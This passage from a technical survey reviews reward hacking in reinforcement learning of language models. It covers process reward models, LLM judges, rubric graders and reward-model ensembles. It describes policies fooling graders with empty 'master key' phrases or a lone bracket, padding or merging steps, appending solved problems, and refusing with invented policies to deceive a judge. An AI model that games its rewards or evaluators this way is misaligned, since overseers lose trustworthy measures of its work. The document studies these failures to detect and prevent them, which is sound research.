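$$(s_k - s_{k+1}) + (s_{k+1} - s_{k+2}) + \dots + s_{K-1} = s_k$$

Each step before the last gets its own score as credit, no matter how many steps follow it. The last step gets credit only from the answer check.

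The table shows accuracy on MATH after training with each reward. One column gives accuracy for the policy's most likely answer, and the other for answers sampled at random. All the trained policies also received the reward for right answers. An epoch is one pass through the training questions.

| Added reward | Most likely answer | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
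| None | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Outcome reward model | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Step scores with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Step scores with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Step scores with both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Normalising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, only delayed the collapse. Clip and Delta prevented it, but there is weaker evidence that step scores then add much. Across six models, using both rules changed the accuracy of the most likely answer by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with the answer check alone. The accuracy of sampled answers rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Differences this small could partly be chance, although sampled answers improved for all six models.

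Neither rule makes a useful step earn more reward than an empty one. Under Delta, an empty step that scores 0.9 earns 0.2 more than a useful but riskier step that scores 0.7. Since a right answer earns 5 points, the riskier step gives a higher expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 4 percentage points.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another formula, in which a step's reward is the logarithm of the predicted probability that the step is correct. Five steps at 0.9 then earn a total of −0.53 and twenty earn −2.11, so padding lowers the total reward. However, a single step at 0.9 earns −0.11, so the formula also rewards the policy for writing as few steps as possible.

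### Crediting the weakest step

When a process reward model ranks finished solutions, its user often judges each one by its lowest step score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that training should do the same. Their method, PURE, uses what they call min-form credit assignment. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score and $n$ is the number of steps, the credit for step $t$ is

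$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(s_t, \dots, s_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the weakest one gets the weakest step's score, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get nothing. In practice, PURE approximates this rule by multiplying each score by a weight:

$$s_k^* = \frac{e^{-s_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-s_j/T}}\; s_k$$

Low scores get most of the weight, and as $T$ approaches zero, the lowest score gets all of it. Training code can then add up the weighted scores as usual. Solution B of the fraction problem has the invented scores 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.05 and 0.30. At the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, their weighted sum is 0.07, close to the lowest score of 0.05.

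The next table compares the rules on the padding example and on solution B, leaving out any reward for the final answer.

| Rule | Five useful steps | Twenty empty steps | Credit for lines 1 to 5 of solution B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 18 | 3.29, 2.30, 1.32, 0.35, 0.30 |
| Clip ($\eta = 0.8$) | 0 | 0 | −1.25, −1.25, −1.25, −1.25, −0.50 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.05, 0 |
| Weakest step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0 |

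Delta separates the sound lines from the false one most clearly. The weakest-step rule penalizes lines 1 to 3 for the error in line 4, much as an outcome reward would penalize them for a wrong answer.

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K's human labels and used it to train three Qwen models. One of their examples shows that summing step rewards can reinforce the wrong behavior even without padding. The policy wrote three planning steps and then six solution steps, some of which were wrong. Under the sum, the planning steps had advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every solution step had a negative advantage. The update therefore trained the policy to plan without solving anything. Under the weakest-step rule, all nine advantages were negative, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

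When step scores were summed, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the policy averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the weakest-step rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps needed with answer matching. This speedup supports the claim that step scores improve credit assignment.

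But at step 270, the policy trained only on step scores began to hack the reward. It answered with irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. A process reward model of this kind scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can't lower the score of a harmless opening when no solution follows. The weakest-step rule doesn't prevent this, because a solution with one harmless step has no weak step. The researchers saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone.

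They reduced the problem by adding a reward for matching the known answer on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. Step scores remained the only reward for the rest. This run was about as stable as one with answer matching on every problem. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Answer matching on all problems | Step scores only | Step scores and 800 answers |
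|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

These figures come from the best saved copy of each policy, so they leave out the damage from later reward hacking. The result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends heavily on AMC23, a small set of competition problems, where the policy trained with the mixed reward scored 82.5% and the policies trained with the other two rewards each scored 60.0%. Without AMC23, all three averages for that model lie between 45% and 46%. For the other two models, the mixed reward still beats answer matching by more than 3 points when AMC23 is excluded.

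Checking against known answers does not remove the risk entirely. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, the mixed run collapsed at step 365, in only five updates. The policy had started to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that ended in right answers. The answer check accepted them, and the process reward model did not penalise the repetition, which was absent from its training data.

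Another failure arose because one version calculated advantages in a way that penalised answers with more steps. The software split solutions into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and its whole solution counted as one step. In one such solution, the policy had to find a median of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32, but it placed the triangle wrongly on a coordinate grid and gave √545, about 23.3, instead of 30.

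### Stress tests of process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* tested what process reward models measure, first by changing solutions in controlled ways and then by training policies on the scores. For the first test, GPT-4o altered solutions from ProcessBench. Some edits kept the reasoning intact, while others broke it or removed its connection to the question. The table shows the average change in score, where scores range from 0 to 1.

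| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Phrases within a step reordered | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

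A good reward model should keep its score for the first four changes and lower it sharply for most of the others. Both models kept their scores for the first four but responded unevenly to the harmful changes. Removing the question had a small effect, which agrees with what Xu and colleagues found.

The claim that the two models fail on opposite tests is less well supported, because parts of the paper's text do not match these averages. According to the text, the Skywork model reliably penalises swapped questions and the Qwen model mostly misses them, yet the Qwen model's average drop is larger. According to a caption, the Qwen model misses inserted assumptions, but its score fell by 0.78 on average. Some small drops may also be reasonable. In the paper's example, the inserted assumption is that two numbers are greater than 20, which need not make the later calculation wrong.

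The researchers also used the reward models' gradients to search for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search was much more successful against a smaller Skywork model than against the two 7B models.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, without an answer check, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. One run used the smaller Skywork reward model and rewarded each solution with the score of its last step. The other used the Qwen reward model and the solution's lowest step score.

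With the Skywork model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the policy wrote elaborate wrong solutions and accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which got a perfect score because it contains no error.

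The second result is similar to what happened in PURE at step 270. Both reward models had learned to detect errors, and both policies learned to avoid errors by not attempting the problem.

The researchers tested how much of the Skywork model's rising reward came from style by rewording the trained policy's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, which the policy had not trained on. If the reward came from the mathematical content, rewording should hardly change it.

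| Solutions to AIME 2025 | Average reward |
|---|---|
| From the policy before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained policy | 0.641 |
| From the trained policy, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Ordinary rewording lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average, so most of the loss probably reflects phrasing that the policy had learned. The remaining 57% may come from wrong content that the reward model overrates, so it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

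The experiment doesn't show that the same reward models would fail on problems the policy can sometimes solve. Its 1.5-billion-parameter policy could solve almost no AIME problems before training, so nearly every group of answers contained only wrong ones, and GRPO could do little except learn which wrong answers the reward model preferred. That is a realistic danger on hard problems. PURE provides better evidence about problems within the policy's ability, because its policies could already solve many of their problems and still learned to hack the step scores.

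### When step scores have helped

Several later experiments improved on answer matching by judging the reasoning, usually with a safeguard against the kinds of hacking described above. The simplest safeguard is to let a known answer override the process score. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a right answer always gets 1.0, a particular near miss gets 0.6, and other solutions get credit for partial progress. Because policies tend to repeat early steps that earn partial credit, the scorer also subtracts 0.3 from solutions that loop without reaching the answer.

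*PAPO* uses known answers differently, by comparing the quality of reasoning only among solutions with right answers. A language model gives each solution's reasoning a single grade of 0, 0.5 or 1. The total advantage is

$$A_{\text{total}} = A_{\text{out}} + A_{\text{proc}}$$

where $A_{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage from answer matching. $A_{\text{proc}}$ is the grade after normalisation among the right answers, and it is zero for wrong answers.

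In the fraction problem, solutions A and B have the right answer, so their $A_{\text{out}}$ is +1, while C and D have −1. If A's reasoning gets a grade of 1 and B's gets 0, their values of $A_{\text{proc}}$ are +1 and −1. The totals for A, B, C and D are then +2, 0, −1 and −1. Training no longer makes B's false algebra more likely, and a high grade for reasoning cannot raise the total of a solution with a wrong answer.

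This restriction made a large difference. When the grade was the only reward, accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0%, but then answers grew longer and accuracy later fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 training steps, while the reward approached its maximum. This happened even though the judge could see a reference solution. Plain answer matching peaked at 46.3%, and *PAPO*'s combination of the two peaked at 51.3%. Across five models and six benchmarks, the combination did better in 28 of 30 comparisons. Since the judge grades whole solutions, these results are evidence for rewarding good reasoning but not for assigning credit to individual steps.

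Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a process reward model without known answers or any other correctness labels. They used the probabilities that a language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step, and judged several solutions together. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 4% higher accuracy when trained on the resulting scores than when trained on answer matching. Policies still sometimes hacked this reward model, but less often and less severely than one trained on labelled steps.

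*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison. The researchers produced step labels without known answers by having a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on whether each step was correct. They used these labels to train a generative process reward model, which explains its judgement of each step before giving a final verdict. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using only the final verdict as the reward. The policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% after training on answer matching, and scored higher on all six.

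A version that judged each step without written explanations reached only 44.1%, so the explanations seem to account for most of the gain. The reward model was larger than the policy and had learned from an even larger one, so the policy may have benefited from the mathematical ability of both larger models as well as the step-by-step format.

Rahman and colleagues then tried three ways of using the individual step verdicts in training. The best was Selective Advantage, which keeps a solution's positive advantage only for steps judged correct and its negative advantage only for steps judged incorrect, and sets the advantage of all other steps to zero. It averaged 44.0% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone and 38% for answer matching. This is the most direct evidence here that credit for individual steps can help.

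Each method of using the verdicts also created a new way to hack the reward. One version added the share of correct steps to the reward. With one wrong step out of five, that share is 80%, but the policy can raise it to 95% by splitting the correct work into 19 trivial steps. Policies did this, and this version had the lowest accuracy of the four. Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and policies responded by putting the whole solution into one step. Because the reward model found few errors in very long solutions, Selective Advantage also led to excessive splitting unless the researchers penalised it.

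Policies also exploited the reward model's final verdict. When the format was unrestricted, they appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved, and the reward model gave the answer a perfect score even though it solved the wrong problem. Allowing only one final answer and no text after it prevented this.

Penalties for repetition are another partial remedy. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded a policy for each sentence that was faithful to a source text, and the policy learned to write true sentences that added nothing. The paper then penalised sentences that closely resembled an earlier one. The penalty depends only on the closest match, because adding up every resemblance would penalise useful steps in long solutions. But a similarity test is itself a proxy. When Cheng and colleagues withheld the reward from solutions that a repetition detector had flagged,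 their policy learned to evade the detector by repeating itself in different words.

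## Language models as verifiers and judges

Language models now score steps in training, as in *ScalePRM*, and do several other judging tasks. What a policy can exploit depends partly on what the judge is given.

### Three judging tasks

In the simplest task, the judge receives the question, the policy's answer and a correct reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. In rubric grading, it receives a list of criteria, usually specific to the question, and checks whether the response meets each one. Without a reference answer or a rubric, the judge has to rate the quality of the response on its own.

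For the fraction problem, a judge given the answer, 14, only has to recognise that "28/2" is the same number. A rubric might give 3 points for the right equation, 3 for solving it without an algebra mistake and 4 for stating that the numerator is 14. Solution B, with its two cancelling sign errors, should then get 7 points out of 10, and solution D, which reports the denominator, should get 6. A judge with neither the answer nor a rubric has to solve the problem and find B's errors without help.

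Some of the crudest known hacks work against judges that only have to compare a response with a known answer, even though this is the simplest task for a judge and might be expected to be the hardest to exploit.

### What fixed rules miss

A program can also compare two answers, but it may not recognise the same answer written in another form. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often this happens. They collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematical training sets and had GPT-4o label each answer as right or wrong. They then tested three widely used checking programs on the answers from one strong reasoning model.

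Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was above 99% in nearly every case. Recall, the share of right answers that the program accepts, was lower. For example, one program rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. The paper gives an average recall of 86%, which matches the simplest program's recall. That program mostly compares strings. The two programs that can interpret mathematical notation average 92% and 93%.

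Recall fell as the questions became harder and the models answering them became stronger. It was 78% to 88% on Skywork-OR1, the most difficult of the four sets, and 35% to 58% on WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance. Differences in notation are only one cause of false negatives, but they cause more of them as the policy becomes more capable.

Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid verifier. A program checks each answer, and a language model rechecks only the answers the program rejects. With a small DeepSeek reasoning model as the second checker, recall on the DeepScaleR training set rose from 93.5% to 96.8%, while precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%.

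They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR. The policy's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.0% before training, 55.0% after training with the program alone and 57.3% with the hybrid. The hybrid took about a quarter more training time, but the program-only run didn't catch up even when given extra computation. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 15.3% to 20.4%.

### A more accurate verifier and a worse policy

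To make the second checker more accurate, the researchers fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the difficult answers that the program had rejected, the model's average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

Training with the fine-tuned verifier went well until about iteration 450. The training reward then surged, while the reward GPT-4o would have given the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or with long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier accepted both. The same thing happened at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified.

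For each training set, the first two columns of the table give average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks, and the last gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. General-Verifier is another group's fine-tuned model.

| Verifier used in training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Program only | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
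| Program and original DeepSeek model | 57.3% | – | – |
| Program and fine-tuned DeepSeek model | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| Program and General-Verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

The mathematics figures come from each policy's best checkpoint, so they leave out most of the damage after the collapse. General-Verifier was more accurate than the fine-tuned DeepSeek model and also gave better results, so higher accuracy does not itself make a verifier worse for training.

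Accuracy failed as a predictor because a lone bracket hardly ever appears among ordinary attempts, so it barely affects the measured error rate, like the hypothetical phrase in the section on bias. Suppose a verifier accepts some fixed pattern on a share $f$ of questions. A policy that solves a share $p$ of its problems earns more from the pattern than from honest attempts if

$$f > p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

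where $a$ and $b$ are the error rates on ordinary answers. In later tests, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that the fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.05, the bracket pays better for any policy that solves fewer than about 64% of its problems.

The hybrid design does not protect against this, because the program correctly rejects the bracket but then passes it to the language model, whose verdict becomes the reward.

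Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the verifier's weakness. The original DeepSeek model received only the two answers, while the fine-tuned version also received the question. Other experiments suggest that including the question can make a judge easier to fool.

The "oracle" in these experiments is also a model, GPT-4o, which labelled the test answers, supplied the judgements for fine-tuning and measured the divergence during training. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is little evidence of how well GPT-4o labels answers that a policy has learned to write for a judge. However, accuracy on the benchmarks also fell, so the conclusion that the policy got worse doesn't depend on GPT-4o alone.

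### Stock phrases that pass as answers

Much larger judges have the same weakness. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found it when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with known answers, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times as large, as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence surged despite a KL penalty.

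Afterwards, the policy answered 94% of 5,000 new questions with only the words "Thought Process:". Most of its other responses were phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge rated about 90% of these empty responses as correct, even though it had the reference answers.

The researchers then tested ten such responses, which they call "master keys", on a range of judges. The keys included a blank space, punctuation marks and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table shows each judge's false positive rates on five sets of questions alongside its agreement with people on ordinary answers.

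| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Average false positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-7B agree with people about equally often, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts two-thirds of the empty responses, while Master-RM-7B accepts almost none. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as the answer to more than half of the GSM8K questions, its worst result. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH questions. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Lyu and colleagues tested a 2026 model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 14 similar patterns, and it accepted essentially only one.

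Removing the question from the judge's prompt lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the policy's response. Removing the question helped less outside mathematics. On a set of open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers are equivalent, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

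Master-RM-7B is a repaired judge made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 examples of judged answers, plus 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence and each labeled "no". The added sentences included none of the ten test phrases, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of forbidden answers.

The added examples account for only part of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B. Multi-sub RM, trained from the same model on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone, lowered the average false positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra examples lowered it further to 0.1% and helped most in the worst cases. In the DeepSeek experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning made the verifier easier to fool with most of the tested patterns. The effect of fine-tuning evidently depends on the data and the prompt. A low false positive rate on ten fixed responses also doesn't show whether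 a policy could learn other ways to fool the verifier over thousands of training updates.

### Which weakness a policy finds first

The DeepSeek results contain a puzzle. The original model accepted many nonsense answers in static tests, yet the policy didn't exploit it. Huang and colleagues suggested that the policy was too weak to find the flaws. Lyu and colleagues tested a more specific explanation, that a policy can learn a trick only if it already produces it occasionally and the judge then rewards it. They define a pattern's exposure as

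$$\text{exposure} = N s f$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $s$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and $f$ is the judge's false positive rate for it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% and passes 90% of the time earns about one.

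Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, naturally produced such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, replacing some of them with 14 kinds of nonsense in proportions that varied between runs. They recorded each pattern's exposure, then trained the policy with GRPO against one of seven judges.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, while the pattern with the highest false positive rate came first in only six. Exposure also explains the puzzle about the two DeepSeek verifiers. The original model accepted "{" on 13% of problems and the fine-tuned one on 63%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the original in one of three runs and the fine-tuned one in all three.

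The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation. When a randomly chosen exploited pattern was compared with an unexploited one, the exploited pattern had the higher exposure 97.4% of the time and the higher false positive rate 93.7% of the time. Predicting that less accurate judges would be exploited more was right only 37.9% of the time, worse than guessing. This figure is based on only four judges, so it isn't good evidence that accurate judges are more vulnerable in general.

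Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the policy initially solved about 17% of the time, and never on easy ones, where the success rate was 76%. On a hard problem, the nonsense answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. Honest attempts also earn less reward on hard problems, so the nonsense answer needs less to beat them, as the inequality above shows.

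In four further runs, a fixed rule blocked one pattern. In at least three, the policy then exploited another pattern, the one exposure had predicted. Blocking known tricks one at a time may therefore just change which trick the policy learns.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers planted the patterns, which together made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In six later runs they planted only two patterns, in a combined 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure still predicted the winner each time. With no planted patterns, the policy did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. Longer runs with more responses per step would give it many more chances to find an exploit. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses per batch, 32 times as many as this experiment, which may be why their policy found the bracket unaided.

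### Rubrics and their two kinds of failure

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to questions that have no single right answer, such as what a patient should do about a symptom. If all the criteria describe desirable features, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader decides that the response meets it and 0 otherwise.

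The reward can be wrong even if every criterion is sensible. In the fraction example, a grader that misses the sign errors would give solution B the full 10 points instead of 7. A better grader would fix that, but if the rubric had no criterion about algebra, even a perfect grader would give B full marks.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics but did not influence the training.

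Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which a response had newly gained credit. They define the exploitation rate as the share of this credit that all three panel members rejected.

| Training run | Grader's agreement with panel | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
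| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Increases in these rates are better evidence of exploitation than the rates themselves, because some new credit would appear between checkpoints by chance even if the policy learned nothing, and much of that credit would be wrong. The steady rates under GPT-OSS-120B could therefore reflect ordinary grading errors, exploitation, or both.

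With GPT-4o-mini as the medical grader, the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, so it gave no sign that training should stop. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the HealthBench score was still improving at the last checkpoint.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it implied something it should have stated, or when it was merely on the right topic. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the 53,447 cases.

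To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from before and after training. For the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

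The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing facts that a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained policy wrote much longer responses with more claims, including more incorrect ones. The researchers did not retrain with a rebalanced rubric, so the evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

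HealthBench also uses rubrics that mostly reward inclusion, so the steady improvement there under GPT-OSS-120B doesn't rule out the same problem. The panel's overall preference isn't the true reward either, since all three members are language models and may share some preferences. Each configuration was trained only once.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this uncertainty by planting a known bias. They added 0.5 to the score of any response with a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format or self-praise, and used the score without the bonus as the cleaner measure. They trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six. The other two settings probably involved features that the model rarely produced, which would fit an explanation based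 on exposure.

The policy began exploiting a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to occur in good responses early in training. In the instruction-following runs, exploitation began at step 116 for favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful responses, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was less common in them. Normal training seems to make such a feature more frequent before the policy starts optimising for the bonus itself. This pattern comes from only six runs.

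Rewarding self-praise did the most damage. The policy's score on an instruction-following benchmark rose from 31.7% to 33.3% after training without a bonus, but fell to 23.7% after training with a bonus for self-praise.

### Judges that reason before they decide

A judge that writes out its reasoning might detect that a response is empty or irrelevant. But the policy can also steer that reasoning, for instance by opening with a confident claim that its answer is correct. Huang and colleagues argue for verifiers without written reasoning partly for this reason. In their static tests, xVerify-3B-Ia, a discriminative verifier, accepted at most 1.1% of answers for each of six main types of nonsense.

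They also used it as the second checker in a hybrid verifier and trained a policy on DeepScaleR. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7%, compared with 20.4% with the original DeepSeek model, and did not collapse late in training. Lyu and colleagues found that their policy never exploited a smaller xVerify model either.

These results are good evidence for xVerify but weaker evidence for discriminative verifiers in general, because xVerify was also trained on different data from the other verifiers. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the standard prompt asked for only "YES" or "NO", so the judges wrote no reasoning that an input could steer, yet many still accepted empty responses most of the time.

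Adding written reasoning and a majority vote over five judgements had mixed effects in the same tests. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On GSM8K alone, the smaller model's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. A judge's training probably matters more than whether it writes out its reasoning. Still, accuracy was higher with *ScalePRM*'s written verdicts, which suggests that explanations can make a reward more useful.

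In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the most controlled comparison of judges that work without a reference answer. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a gold judge to score responses to general instructions from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores, some directly and some after written reasoning, and used them as judges in GRPO training. Once trained, both kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree on fixed responses.

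Training policies with judges that scored directly led to over-optimisation. With reasoning judges, the gold score rose to a very high level and stayed there. Training with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced a higher gold score than training with a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly.

But when the researchers read the responses, they found that the best policies had learned to deceive the gold judge as well. In a typical response, the model refused the request, cited an invented usage policy against it, and then judged its own refusal appropriate. Llama-3.1-8B learned this strategy even though the judges' instructions included a rule meant to catch manipulative responses. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, the trained Llama model's responses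 beat the baseline model's about 90% of the time, and it ranked above much stronger models.

Reasoning judges followed the gold judge more closely under optimisation than direct-scoring judges did, including in its mistakes, but only if they had been trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. Training them on its scores alone worked less well, and giving the direct-scoring judges rubrics from the gold judge did not close the gap. Longer reasoning led to higher gold scores.

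The gold judge clearly shared mistakes with the judges that learned from it, whereas shared mistakes were only a possibility in Gao and colleagues' experiment. A graph of the gold scores would have shown successful training with no sign of over-optimisation. The tasks were general instructions without known answers, so it is unclear whether a reasoning judge with a reference answer would be as easy to deceive.

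## Ways of making a learned reward model more reliable

The best argument that these failures can be managed is that a reward model only has to be accurate on the answers the current policy writes, and training makes its worst mistakes more common and therefore easier to find. In the earlier example, answers citing an invented theorem made up 1% of the starting policy's output, but 17% after training with a penalty strength of 0.04. A developer who labels 100 fresh answers would expect to find one such answer before training and 17 afterwards, which is enough to correct the reward model before training continues.

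Correcting one error may only lead to another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one nonsense pattern, their policy learned a different one. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that address many errors at once. Some combine several reward models so that one model's mistakes have less effect. Others improve a single model with harder training examples, written reasoning or a check on its outputs.

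### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. If one member gives an answer a very high score and the others don't, the disagreement suggests an error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of $k$ members:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{penalised}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

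The last formula subtracts the variance of the members' scores, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement counts. The table applies all three formulas to invented scores from five members, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Wrong, overrated by one member | 0, 0, 0, 1, 14 | 3 | 0 | −12.2 |
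| Wrong, overrated by every member | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |

Averaging the members' scores ranks the answer that one member overrates above the right answer. Taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement ranks the right answer above the overrated one, but neither method helps with the last answer, because the members agree on its score.

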